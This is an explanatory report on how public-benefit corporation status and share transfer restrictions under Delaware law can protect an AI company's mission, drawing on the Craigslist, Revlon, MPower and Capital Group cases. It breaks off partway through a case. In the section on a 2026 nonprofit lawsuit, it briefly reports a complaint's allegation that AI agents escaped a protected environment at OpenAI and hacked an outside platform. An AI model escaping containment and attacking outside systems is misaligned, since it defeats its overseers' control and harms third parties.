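# Public-benefit corporation status and share transfer restrictions as ways to protect an AI company's mission

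## How a company can lose its purpose, and the Craigslist case

Founders use public-benefit corporation status and share transfer restrictions to hold a company to a stated mission. A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. A transfer restriction is a rule in a charter, bylaw or contract that limits who may sell, buy or hold shares, or on what terms. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Inflection AI have all been PBCs at some time, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also limited who may buy their shares.

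Both tools are attempts at a mission lock, a legal arrangement meant to stop a company from abandoning its stated purpose, even if its owners or managers later want to. It is hard to hold them to that purpose once they want something else. Owners often do, and one common reason is liquidity, the ability of shareholders to turn their shares into cash. An early employee whose shares are worth millions on paper would like to sell them, and the highest bidder may have no interest in the mission.

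### Who decides what in a company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are, so Delaware corporate law governs them. A Delaware company's charter, called the certificate of incorporation, sets its purpose and the rights of each class of shares. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Changing the charter or merging with another company normally requires a board resolution and then a majority of the shareholders' votes.

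An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a charter can separate the two. A non-voting share has a claim on profits but no general vote. A control share carries votes, or the power to choose directors, with little or no claim on profits. Anthropic has issued a single control share to a trust, whose five trustees vote it as a unit, earn nothing from it and cannot sell it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Associated Press). Investors can therefore be entitled to nearly all of a company's future profits without controlling it.

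Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first. If directors of an ordinary solvent company breach these duties, shareholders are the only outsiders with standing (the legal right to sue), so customers, employees and the general public cannot. Even shareholders find it hard to win, because under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information, and do not overturn decisions that have a rational business purpose.

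### Five routes

A company can lose its mission in five ways.

1. Its directors favour profit. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the words had no legal force and, as Ortutay notes, critics have accused the company of leaving them behind.
2. Its owners replace the directors. An investor who gathers a majority of the votes can elect a new board.
3. Its owners amend the charter. A Delaware judge, Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, described how two of Craigslist's three shareholders rewrote its charter by signing a consent form, and told the third two days later.
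4. The company is sold. Twitter went to Elon Musk in 2022.
5. Its staff and assets leave. At OpenAI in November 2023 the prospect alone was enough: Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Sam Altman back as chief executive four days after the board had fired him.

A company can lose its purpose in any of these five ways, so a mission lock, such as PBC status, a transfer restriction or a control share, should be judged by which of them it prevents.

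An ordinary Delaware company has almost no protection against losing its purpose. If its charter mentions a mission, the board and a majority of the votes can delete it. The people the mission is supposed to serve cannot sue. Even directors who want to pursue the mission may do so only as far as they can connect it with value for shareholders, and Craigslist's owners lost in court because they could not make that connection.

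### eBay v. Newmark

Craig Newmark started Craigslist in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. It became the most-used classified advertising site in the United States, with only about thirty-four employees. Nearly all ads were free, and the company charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Newmark and his chief executive, James Buckmaster, thought of the business as a community service and saw no need to make more money from it.

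From 2002 the third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, pressed for more paid listings. When Newmark and Buckmaster resisted, he began to look for a buyer for his shares. The auction company eBay bought them in August 2004 for $32 million, of which Knowlton got half and Newmark and Buckmaster got $8 million each. After the sale, Newmark owned 42.6% of Craigslist, Buckmaster 29% and eBay 28.4%.

Newmark and Buckmaster signed a pact to vote each other onto the three-seat board. eBay could fill the remaining seat because Craigslist used cumulative voting, which gives each share one vote for every open seat and lets a shareholder put all of them on one candidate. With three seats open, eBay's 28.4% stake gave it 85.2 votes for every 100 shares outstanding. Newmark and Buckmaster together had 214.8, or 71.6 for each of three candidates, too few to keep eBay's candidate out. Under this system, a shareholder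 with more than a quarter of the shares can always fill one of three open seats.

The three owners also held a right of first refusal over one another's shares, which meant that if an outsider offered to buy one owner's shares, the others could buy them first on the same terms. eBay could veto charter changes that would hurt it. It had also insisted on being free to compete with Craigslist, but if it opened a job-listings site in the United States, it would lose the veto and its own shares would become freely saleable. eBay did this in June 2007, when it launched a rival called Kijiji in 220 American cities. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake. Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, replied that she would be glad to buy the rest of Craigslist instead.

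After working with their lawyers for six months, Newmark and Buckmaster approved three measures on 1 January 2008, first as directors and then as majority shareholders. eBay sued, arguing that the two men, who together controlled the company, had breached their duties to it as a minority shareholder. Chandler, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery (a specialist business court that sits without a jury), ruled in September 2010 after a nine-day trial. He applied a different standard to each measure.

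The new charter staggered the board, so one seat came up for election each year instead of three. eBay could no longer choose a director by concentrating its votes on one of several open seats. Chandler upheld this change under the lenient business judgment rule. He reasoned that minority shareholders in Delaware have no right to a board seat, that eBay had given up its veto when it chose to compete, and that keeping a competitor away from confidential board discussions was a rational goal.

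Chandler cancelled the share issue. Craigslist had offered shareholders one new share for every five on which they granted the company a right of first refusal. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just under the 25% it needed for a board seat. Because the two men had approved the offer as directors and accepted it as shareholders, they had to prove that it was entirely fair, and they could not. Their own shares already carried a right of first refusal in each other's favour, so they gave up almost nothing. eBay could sell its shares to anyone, and accepting the offer would have made them worth less, because few outsiders will pay to study a company and make an offer that insiders can match. Chandler accepted that a company may sometimes use such a right to choose its shareholders (the law of transfer restrictions sets the conditions), but found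 that Newmark and Buckmaster had done so for personal and sentimental reasons and at eBay's expense.

The court also struck down the rights plan, and here the argument was about purpose. A rights plan, or poison pill, lets the other shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing once someone's holding crosses a set threshold, which heavily dilutes that person's stake. Craigslist set the threshold at 15% for an outsider and at a further 0.01% for any of its three existing owners, so in practice eBay could no longer sell its stake in one block. Because directors can use a pill to protect themselves, judges require more than a rational purpose. The directors must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion.

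Newmark and Buckmaster argued that after they died, their heirs might sell to eBay, which would drop the public-service mission and start charging. The plan was a full mission lock, an attempt to bind future owners, and Chandler rejected it on several grounds. He found as a fact that the two had adopted it to punish eBay for competing. He found no proof that Craigslist's "culture" earned its shareholders anything. He also thought the plan fit its stated goal poorly, because the two could protect the culture as long as they held a majority, no matter who bought eBay's shares.

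Chandler based these findings on the rule that concern for anyone other than shareholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". He said he admired the two men's wish to serve communities. But they had chosen a for-profit form and taken millions of dollars from an investor, and the directors of such a company must work to make it more valuable to its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected.

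The ruling was narrower than an order to maximise profit. Chandler did not tell Craigslist to charge for a single advertisement, and Newmark and Buckmaster kept their majority and their two board seats. eBay sold its stake back to the company in June 2015, in what *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist, ending long legal tussle* (Rao, 2015) described as a confidential settlement. The mission was safe from eBay because Newmark and Buckmaster believed in it and held most of the votes, but the court denied them a way to preserve it after they were gone at the expense of a shareholder who wanted a return.

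### When the company is for sale

Directors have the least freedom to protect a mission when somebody is buying the company. The leading case concerns the cosmetics maker Revlon, whose board tried to shut out one bidder by making a deal with another, partly to protect people who held the company's notes. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, Moore (1986), in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc*, held that directors facing a takeover may consider groups other than shareholders, provided that shareholders get some related benefit. Once a sale is inevitable, directors lose even that freedom and become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, and it is still the law. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a law firm's guide updated in June 2026, describes it as a duty to take reasonable steps to get the best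 price available.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter to show how this can affect a mission. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk and thought him the wrong man to police a public square, he told Ortutay, they would have breached their duties by rejecting his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Gadinis says a public-benefit charter is meant to prevent this situation.

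The conduct of Twitter's directors is at least consistent with his account. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, studied the negotiations and concluded that the company's leaders looked after shareholders and themselves, and set aside the employees and the mission statements that Twitter had professed for years. They take this as support for the view that corporate statements of purpose are "mostly for show". A reply on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, points out that the three scholars do not accuse the directors of breaking the law, and that the outcome should surprise nobody, given how little room Delaware law leaves directors to weigh interests other than shareholders'. The two readings differ over whom to blame, but on both, the mission statement had no effect on how the directors handled the offer.

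Gadinis may overstate the point, because the Revlon duty does not begin when a bidder appears. In *Lyondell v. Ryan* (2009), shareholders complained that directors had done nothing for two months after a potential buyer signalled its interest. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with the directors, and the law firm Perkins Coie concludes from the ruling that a board may use its business judgment to decide not to respond. So Musk's offer did not by itself oblige Twitter's board to sell, but the board would have had difficulty justifying a refusal. Delaware judges respect a board's belief that the company will be worth more than the offer, but that is hard to argue when the board's own advisers have said the opposite. Refusing because the directors did not trust Musk with the public square would have resembled the argument that failed for Craigslist.

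Some lawyers conclude that a mission-minded board has little need for a special legal form unless the company is being sold, and they have a good case. Chandler wrote that under the business judgment rule his court would not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture ultimately serve shareholders. Delaware's courts had earlier let the directors of Time Inc., the magazine publisher, defend a culture of journalistic independence against a takeover, although Chandler called that "a muted embrace". A board that says its mission is good for business in the long run will seldom lose in court, and Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they would not make that claim about Craigslist.

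But the discretion belongs to whoever sits on the board. Even if the current directors use it to give advertisements away, their successors can start charging for them, and the site's users cannot sue over the change.

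## Public-benefit corporation law since 2010

In April 2010, five months before the Craigslist decision, Maryland became the first state to offer a "benefit corporation", a for-profit company whose directors must consider people other than its shareholders. Its law drew on a draft promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct, and many other states later followed the draft. Delaware wrote its own, looser version in 2013 and called it the public-benefit corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so its version governs them.

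### What Delaware requires

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law, *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. On matters they don't cover, a PBC is treated like any other Delaware corporation. Its shareholders elect the board and can sell their shares to anyone unless another rule prevents it.

A PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC, and must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests, other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, economic and technological effects. The statute sets no minimum size for the benefit, so almost any business could name something it already does. A founder who wants the stated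 benefit to constrain a later board therefore has to word it carefully.

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and the company's stated public benefit, without weighting or ranking them. A board could therefore claim to have balanced all three whether it kept a service free or started charging for it, and a judge would have little basis for testing that claim.

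Section 365(b) then limits what anyone can do if directors strike a bad balance. Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so naming all of humanity as the beneficiary would not give anyone a claim against the board. The subsection also contains a safe harbor, which treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment ...". The last condition requires only that some sensible person would approve the decision.

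"Disinterested" is also a broad term. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director whose shares would gain $100 million from a decision that favours profit can therefore count as disinterested if everyone else's shares gain in proportion.

Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the subsection, directors without a conflict who fail to balance interests as required are not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally, unless the charter provides otherwise. Under the original 2013 act, the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 122*, each company could write this rule into its own charter. The rule has applied automatically since 2020.

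At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although its charter or bylaws can require both.

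### Who may sue

Under section 367, only shareholders who individually or jointly own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue can enforce the balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock at market value, whichever is less, so it is $2 million for any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Listing makes an enormous difference to a large company. Suppose that a private PBC is worth $965 billion and that all its shares have the same value:

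- While it is private, shareholders need 2% of $965 billion, or $19.3 billion of stock.
- Once it is listed at $83 a share, they need $2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, so 24,097 shares.

The listing reduces the stake needed for standing to sue by a factor of 9,650. Before it, perhaps only the founders, the largest investors or a big group of employees acting together could sue. Afterwards, a single employee with a few million dollars of stock could, as could an advocacy group that bought that much. New shareholders could not challenge earlier decisions, however. The usual way to sue directors is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, and section 327 requires the shareholder to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision.

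The 2% test in section 367 counts shares regardless of their voting power. A trust that holds a single control share might be able to choose most of the board and replace directors, but that share alone might not give it standing to sue them for failing to balance interests as the statute requires.

The 2013 act applied the threshold only to derivative suits. That left some room to argue that a shareholder below it could sue in another way, for instance over harm to the shareholder's own rights. The 2020 amendments, the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, closed the gap by extending the threshold to "any other type of action".

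### The votes to enter and leave

In 2013 Delaware made PBC status hard to adopt and fairly hard to give up. To become a PBC, a company needed approval from 90% of every class of its shares, including shares that normally had no vote, and to stop being one it needed approval from two-thirds of every class. Shareholders who opposed a conversion also had appraisal rights, which let them ask the Court of Chancery to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it in cash.

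The legislature has since loosened these rules twice. The governor signed the first change on 24 June 2015 (Wolters and Matthews, *2015 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2015). It lowered the vote required to become a public-benefit corporation to two-thirds of the voting stock. Giving up that status still required a two-thirds vote, but holders of non-voting shares could no longer vote on it. The second change, in July 2020, repealed the special votes. The table shows the effect on an imaginary company with 600 voting and 400 non-voting shares.

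| Rules from | Approval needed to become a PBC | Approval needed to leave, or to change the named benefit | Smallest holding that could block an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not | 134 non-voting shares, or 201 voting shares |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of voting stock | Two-thirds of voting stock | 201 voting shares |
| 2020 | Majority of voting stock | Majority of voting stock | 300 voting shares |

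Since 2020, a PBC can drop the status by the same procedure as any other charter amendment: the board proposes it, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A PBC can also keep the status but replace a demanding public benefit with a vague one by the same vote. The act applied to existing PBCs too, so a company whose founders had relied on the two-thirds rule lost that protection on 16 July 2020, unless they had also put the rule in the charter.

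Law firms presented the change to clients as help for companies that wanted to become public-benefit corporations. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) notes that appraisal rights had frequently deterred conversions, because a company might have to pay cash to shareholders who objected. That is a fair reason to make conversion easier. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) records that the change also made it easier to give up the status, which the concern about appraisal rights does not explain.

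Founders can still restore the old protection in the company's charter. Delaware allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does, and shareholders can then remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. A charter can also give the holder of a control share a veto. Both protections depend on founders thinking to include them and investors agreeing.

Even a two-thirds rule offers little protection when a few people own most of the company. If Newmark's heirs had sold his stake to eBay, as he and Buckmaster feared, eBay would have held 71% of Craigslist, enough to end PBC status under any version of the Delaware law.

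The legislature has not amended the PBC sections since 2020. In 2025, however, it rewrote section 144, which covers conflicts of interest in all Delaware companies, so that approval by disinterested directors now protects many transactions from challenge. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new rules in February 2026 (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*). The annual amendments of June 2026 (Delaware General Assembly, *Chapter 279*) cover other matters, such as share numbers and dissolution.

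### The stricter model in other states

B Lab's draft became the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which requires more of companies than Delaware's law does. A company under the model act must pursue a "general public benefit", defined as a material positive effect on society and the environment taken as a whole, so one narrow cause is not enough. It must also measure its performance against a standard written by an independent third party and publish a report every year, though the report does not have to be audited.

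The model act also lets more people sue. Shareholders with 2% can bring a "benefit enforcement proceeding", as can any director or anyone else named for that purpose in the company's charter or bylaws. A founder could therefore give standing to a charity or a watchdog group. The court can order the company to change its conduct but cannot make it pay damages for failing to create a public benefit. As in Delaware, the intended beneficiaries cannot sue merely because they are beneficiaries.

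A company can give up the status only if two-thirds of every class of shares vote for it, including classes that ordinarily have no vote. Goodwin found two-thirds thresholds in almost all the states that had passed benefit-corporation laws. Nevada passed its version in 2013 and follows the model on the third-party standard, the annual report and the two-thirds vote. The vote requirement protects minority investors who care about the mission, but it cannot stop a founder who controls enough of the stock. xAI, which was a Nevada benefit corporation, later gave up the status.

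The model act protects a company's mission better of the two, mainly because it requires a vote to give up benefit corporation status and gives more parties standing to sue. The third-party standard may add little for an AI developer, because it has to cover employees, customers, communities and the environment but need not address the particular dangers of the company's product.

### The first ruling on the balancing duty

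Delaware's judges took thirteen years to rule on what PBC directors owe. In the first such ruling, on 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed a suit over a change of control in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, write that no earlier case had given direct guidance.

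The company was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was short of money. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held 25.5% of its common stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. They offered $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a term letting them convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each, later $2.25. The company's last funding round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of MPower and cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%.

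The board left the decision to three directors with no ties to the funds. This committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less. A lawyer for the company recommended a shareholder vote, the chief executive agreed, and holders of more than half the stock asked for one in writing. The committee approved the financing on 28 March without a shareholder vote. The funds also obtained the right to appoint seven directors and a veto over mergers, new shares and the hiring of managers. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for assisting the breach.

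Cook distinguished what directors must do from how closely a court should review whether they did it, two questions that earlier Revlon cases had run together. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because the statute requires them to balance competing interests. He reasoned that a court might still review whether their balancing was reasonable, since a change of control tempts directors to serve their own interests whatever the company's legal form. He called this review "PBC" enhanced scrutiny but did not decide whether it applies.

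He did not need to, because the safe harbor settled the case. The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained that its adviser had not searched hard enough for a better deal, but that concerned only price. Cook ruled that shareholders who claim PBC directors failed to inform themselves must allege facts about all three of the interests that directors have to balance. The shareholders later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they offered no facts and had never used their right to inspect the company's records. For the last condition of the safe harbor, Cook applied the old test for corporate waste. A deal fails that test only if the company gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received the cash it needed.

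This was an odd first victory for the balancing duty, because it helped a committee that had handed control to two funds defeat shareholders who wanted a better price. The committee had not turned down money for the students' sake. Nobody in the case argued on the students' behalf, and Cook did not have to consider how the deal would affect them. His ruling is also a trial court's, and the Delaware Supreme Court could still revise it.

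The decision may make boards discuss the mission more, since a complaint about price alone will now fail. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise directors to inform themselves about each of the three interests and to record in the minutes that they did so. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) also warns boards not to abandon careful process. But a board can hold and record these discussions and still make the same decision it would have made without them.

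### Permission or obligation

The statute's wording requires PBC directors to balance interests, and Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards on takeovers, writes that they "can and must" do so. Critics object that the form permits good conduct without requiring it. A disinterested PBC board is unlikely to lose in court over an informed decision, because beneficiaries and small shareholders cannot sue and the safe harbor covers nearly everything short of waste. Greco and Guarnera describe the safe harbor as a statutory business judgment rule. Directors of ordinary companies already have the protection of the business judgment rule for most decisions, so PBC status changes little from day to day.

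Its defenders reply that permission is valuable where ordinary directors lack it, especially when the company is for sale. Suppose one bidder offers $100 a share and plans to close a free public service, while another offers $95 and will keep it open. Once an ordinary board has decided to sell, the Revlon duty obliges it to take the $100, but a PBC's board may take the $95. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who argued in 2014 that the PBC statute lets directors consider which bidder would be the more responsible owner. Cook also cites Frederick Alexander and other lawyers, who were more cautious that year. They thought judges might closely examine whether a board had obtained as much total value as it could, and defer to it only on how to divide that value between shareholders and the public.

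The 2025 rewrite of section 144 has narrowed this advantage. Greco and Guarnera point out that it may now also protect the sale of an ordinary company if disinterested directors approve the sale in good faith and without gross negligence. But directors of an ordinary company still have a duty to seek the best price, so one who knowingly took $95 to save a free service would struggle to show good faith. A PBC director could record the free service in the minutes as the reason for taking $95.

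The defenders are therefore right about sales, but the critics' main point still holds. Public-benefit corporation status protects directors who accept the $100 as much as those who want to defend the mission.

### A suit that does without the statute

People outside a company who think it endangers the public have to sue under some other law. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute against unfair business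 practices.

The complaint describes AI agents that escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. It also uses the companies' own warnings against them, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

The nonprofits bring the same claim against Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, which are PBCs, and against Google and Meta, which are not. To sue under the balancing duty, they would have needed a qualifying block of shares in each PBC, and the safe harbor would still have been an obstacle. California's law requires a private plaintiff to show that it lost money or property through the unfair practice, but the plaintiff does not have to be a shareholder, and a judge can order the company to stop the practice.

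### PBC status against the five routes

PBC status helps most when someone wants to buy the company. The board can refuse a high bid, or accept a lower one, to protect the mission. But it cannot stop shareholders from selling their own shares to the bidder, and a buyer with a majority can install a new board and end the status. Cash buyers had an easier path even before 2020, because the statute then required a two-thirds vote for mergers in which shareholders received stock in a company without the same public benefit, but did not mention mergers for cash.

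Public-benefit corporation status gives a company's mission little protection against directors who favour profit. They have to consider the mission, but they may give it little weight, and almost nobody can challenge their decision.

The 2020 act removed a real protection by letting owners amend the charter with the same majority vote as in any other Delaware company. A company can restore that protection only through its own charter.

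PBC status does not prevent employees from resigning to join a competitor. The balancing duty and the same safe harbor apply when the board decides whether to license the company's technology or sell part of the business.

Public-benefit corporation (PBC) status also does not prevent owners from replacing the directors with a board that balances profit and public benefit differently. MPower's lenders secured seven board seats through a rescue loan. The PBC statute does not limit who may buy the shares.

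## Legal limits on selling or transferring shares

Section 202 of Delaware's General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *Stock Transfers*) sets out when a restriction on selling or owning shares is valid. The section dates from 1967. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three sections, but not to this one.

### What makes a restriction binding

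A company can restrict share transfers in its charter or bylaws, or shareholders can agree to restrictions in a contract with each other or with the company. The choice determines how a restriction can be removed. Removing one from the charter takes the usual board proposal and shareholder vote. Shareholders can change the bylaws on their own, and many charters give the board the same power. A contractual restriction ends when the parties agree to end it, or on a date or event named in the contract.

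The restriction must be in writing, and the company must note it conspicuously on the share certificate. Many companies no longer issue paper certificates and must instead send each holder a notice within a reasonable time after issuing the shares, which the Delaware Code allows them to do electronically. A restriction disclosed this way binds the holder and anyone who later takes the shares, including heirs and trustees. Without this disclosure, the restriction binds only people who actually know about it.

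In *Henry v. Phixios Holdings, Inc*, Court of Chancery judge Montgomery-Reeves (2017) applied this rule to a small company. Its stockholder agreement let a majority of the voting shareholders take back, at par value, the stock of anyone who harmed the company, for instance by working for a competitor. Jon Henry joined in March 2015 and received 50,000 shares, partly because the company could not yet pay most of his salary. His certificate mentioned no restriction. In August the chief operating officer emailed him the agreement, and he thanked her for it. In July 2016 the shareholders voted to revoke his stock, saying he was competing with the company.

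Montgomery-Reeves ruled that the shareholder still owned his stock. If the stock certificate does not mention a restriction, it binds a shareholder only if they knew of it before acquiring the stock or later agreed to it by vote or contract. Thanking someone for a document is not agreeing to its terms. She reasoned that otherwise a company could attract investors with shares that looked unrestricted while withholding terms that lowered their value.

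Section 202 also exempts existing shares from a new restriction unless their holders voted for it or signed an agreement containing it. If a company has 1,000 shares and the holders of 700 vote to add a right of first refusal to the charter, the right covers those 700 and any shares issued later, but not the other 300. PBC status, by contrast, binds all shareholders once a majority has adopted it. Because of Section 202, Craigslist could not simply impose a right of first refusal on eBay, so it offered eBay new shares in return for one.

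Founders need to adopt transfer restrictions early. Once investors and employees hold unrestricted shares, each can reject the restrictions or ask for something in exchange for accepting them.

### The kinds of restriction

The statute expressly permits several kinds of restriction, which companies often combine:

- **Rights of first refusal.** A shareholder who wants to sell must first offer the shares to the company, or to other people named in the rule, who have a reasonable time to decide.
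- **Consent rules.** The company, or the holders of some class of its shares, must approve a sale or the particular buyer.
- **Ownership caps.** No person or group may own more than a certain amount of the company's stock, or may do so only with approval.
- **Bans on classes of holder.** A company can bar, for example, competitors or foreign governments from owning its shares, provided that its choice is "not manifestly unreasonable".
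- **Compulsory sales and purchases.** A shareholder may have to sell when a specified event occurs, such as leaving the company, or the company may have to buy. The shares can also change hands automatically.

A final clause permits any other lawful restriction, so the list is not exhaustive.

Judges also ask whether a restriction is reasonable. Lamb (2005), in *The Capital Group Companies, Inc. v. Armour*, had to decide how strict that test should be. Capital Group, a private investment company, required all buyers of its stock to sign an agreement that generally kept the stock among employees. If shares passed to an outsider without the company's consent, it could buy them back at a price set by a formula. Timothy Armour, an executive, held his shares through a family trust with his wife, Nina Ritter. When they divorced, she sought a continuing portion of the income from the stock and argued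 that the restrictions were unreasonable as applied to her.

Lamb reviewed the older cases. In 1930 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a right of first refusal that kept a finance company's stock among its employees, because it helped the company achieve the purposes for which it was founded. In 1938 the Court of Chancery doubted the validity of a clause that let a company buy out any shareholder at any time, and whose only stated purpose was to keep shareholders "agreeable" to the board. In 1949 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a ban on selling shares during the life of a voting trust, because the ban had no stated purpose beyond "an unexplained desire to make [the shares] inalienable".

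Capital Group argued that section 202 had abolished the reasonableness test. Lamb disagreed, but he made the test easy to pass. A restriction has to be a reasonable way to achieve a legitimate corporate purpose, and a challenger has to prove that it is not. It need not be the least restrictive rule, and judges look at the rule itself rather than its effect on one shareholder. Section 202(d) conclusively presumes that a restriction has a reasonable purpose if it preserves a tax or regulatory advantage. Capital Group won, even though non-employees had owned about a fifth of its stock for twenty years.

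The statute does not list protecting a mission among those presumed purposes, so a company would have to defend it as a legitimate purpose. Being a PBC helps because the company can argue, as the finance company did in 1930, that the restriction serves the purpose in its charter. Lamb also cites a 2001 ruling that upheld a country club's rules on membership and share transfers because they served the club's social purposes.

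### Why private companies restrict sales

Most private companies restrict share transfers for reasons unrelated to any mission. When a company sells shares privately, it relies on an exemption from registering them with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The buyers generally cannot resell to the public until they have held the shares for a set time or qualify for their own exemption. Careless resales can endanger the company's exemption, so the company requires sellers to show that each sale is lawful.

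Companies also watch how many shareholders they have, because a private company with enough of them must publish financial reports much as a listed one does. Under the JOBS Act of 2012, a company with more than $10 million in assets must do so once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people with high incomes or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their homes). Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, but outsiders who buy from them do. If 400 employees each sold to six different outsiders, the company would gain 2,400 holders. Staying below the limit was one of Capital Group's two reasons for its restrictions, and Lamb held that section 202(d) covers that reason.

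Directors also want to know who owns the company's shares, because a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect company records, as Henry did at Phixios. Few boards would want a competitor to have that right.

A company benefits from being able to relax its transfer restrictions. The board can waive a right of first refusal, approve some buyers and reject others, or arrange a tender offer, in which shareholders may sell a set number of shares at a set price to approved buyers. Lamb thought it sensible for Capital Group to keep this discretion.

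### Control shares that nobody can sell

A transfer restriction meant to protect a mission has to hold even when the board wants to relax it. If a transfer needs only the directors' consent, the restriction works only as long as the directors choose to enforce it. Founders can get more protection by restricting one control share than by restricting every ordinary share. Because the control share pays almost nothing, its holder does not profit from a rising valuation and gives up little by being unable to sell.

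The charter can forbid any transfer of the control share, or allow one only to a successor with the same duties. It can also provide that the share passes automatically to a named replacement if its holder tries to sell. Because the company writes these terms before issuing the share, the protection for existing shares does not block them. Given the 1949 ruling, it would be prudent for the charter to state why nobody may sell the share, and it can cite protecting the mission as a reason.

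Even if the control share cannot be sold, the other owners might try to amend the charter to remove the share's powers. Delaware law normally gives each class of shares a separate vote on an amendment that would harm that class's powers or special rights, so the holder of the only share in a class can veto such an amendment. But that vote does not cover the rest of the charter, including the public benefit it names, and a merger can bring in a new charter without triggering the vote. A founder who wants the holder to have a wider veto has to provide for it explicitly.

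### When a sale breaks the rules

If a shareholder sells in breach of a restriction, the company can refuse to record the buyer as an owner, but a court may still have to decide who owns the shares. Ownership depends partly on whether the sale was void or merely voidable. A voidable sale stands unless somebody challenges it successfully, and a challenge can fail because the challenger went along with the sale at the time, a defence called acquiescence. A void sale never took effect, and nothing anyone did afterwards can make it valid.

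In *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC* (Valihura, 2023), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced an operating agreement that made prohibited transfers of ownership units void, even though the seller had good fairness arguments. Gregory Holifield had co-founded XRI, which recycles water for oil and gas producers, and sold control of it to Morgan Stanley funds in 2016. The agreement prohibited owners from transferring their units, except to an entity they wholly owned and with nothing given in return.

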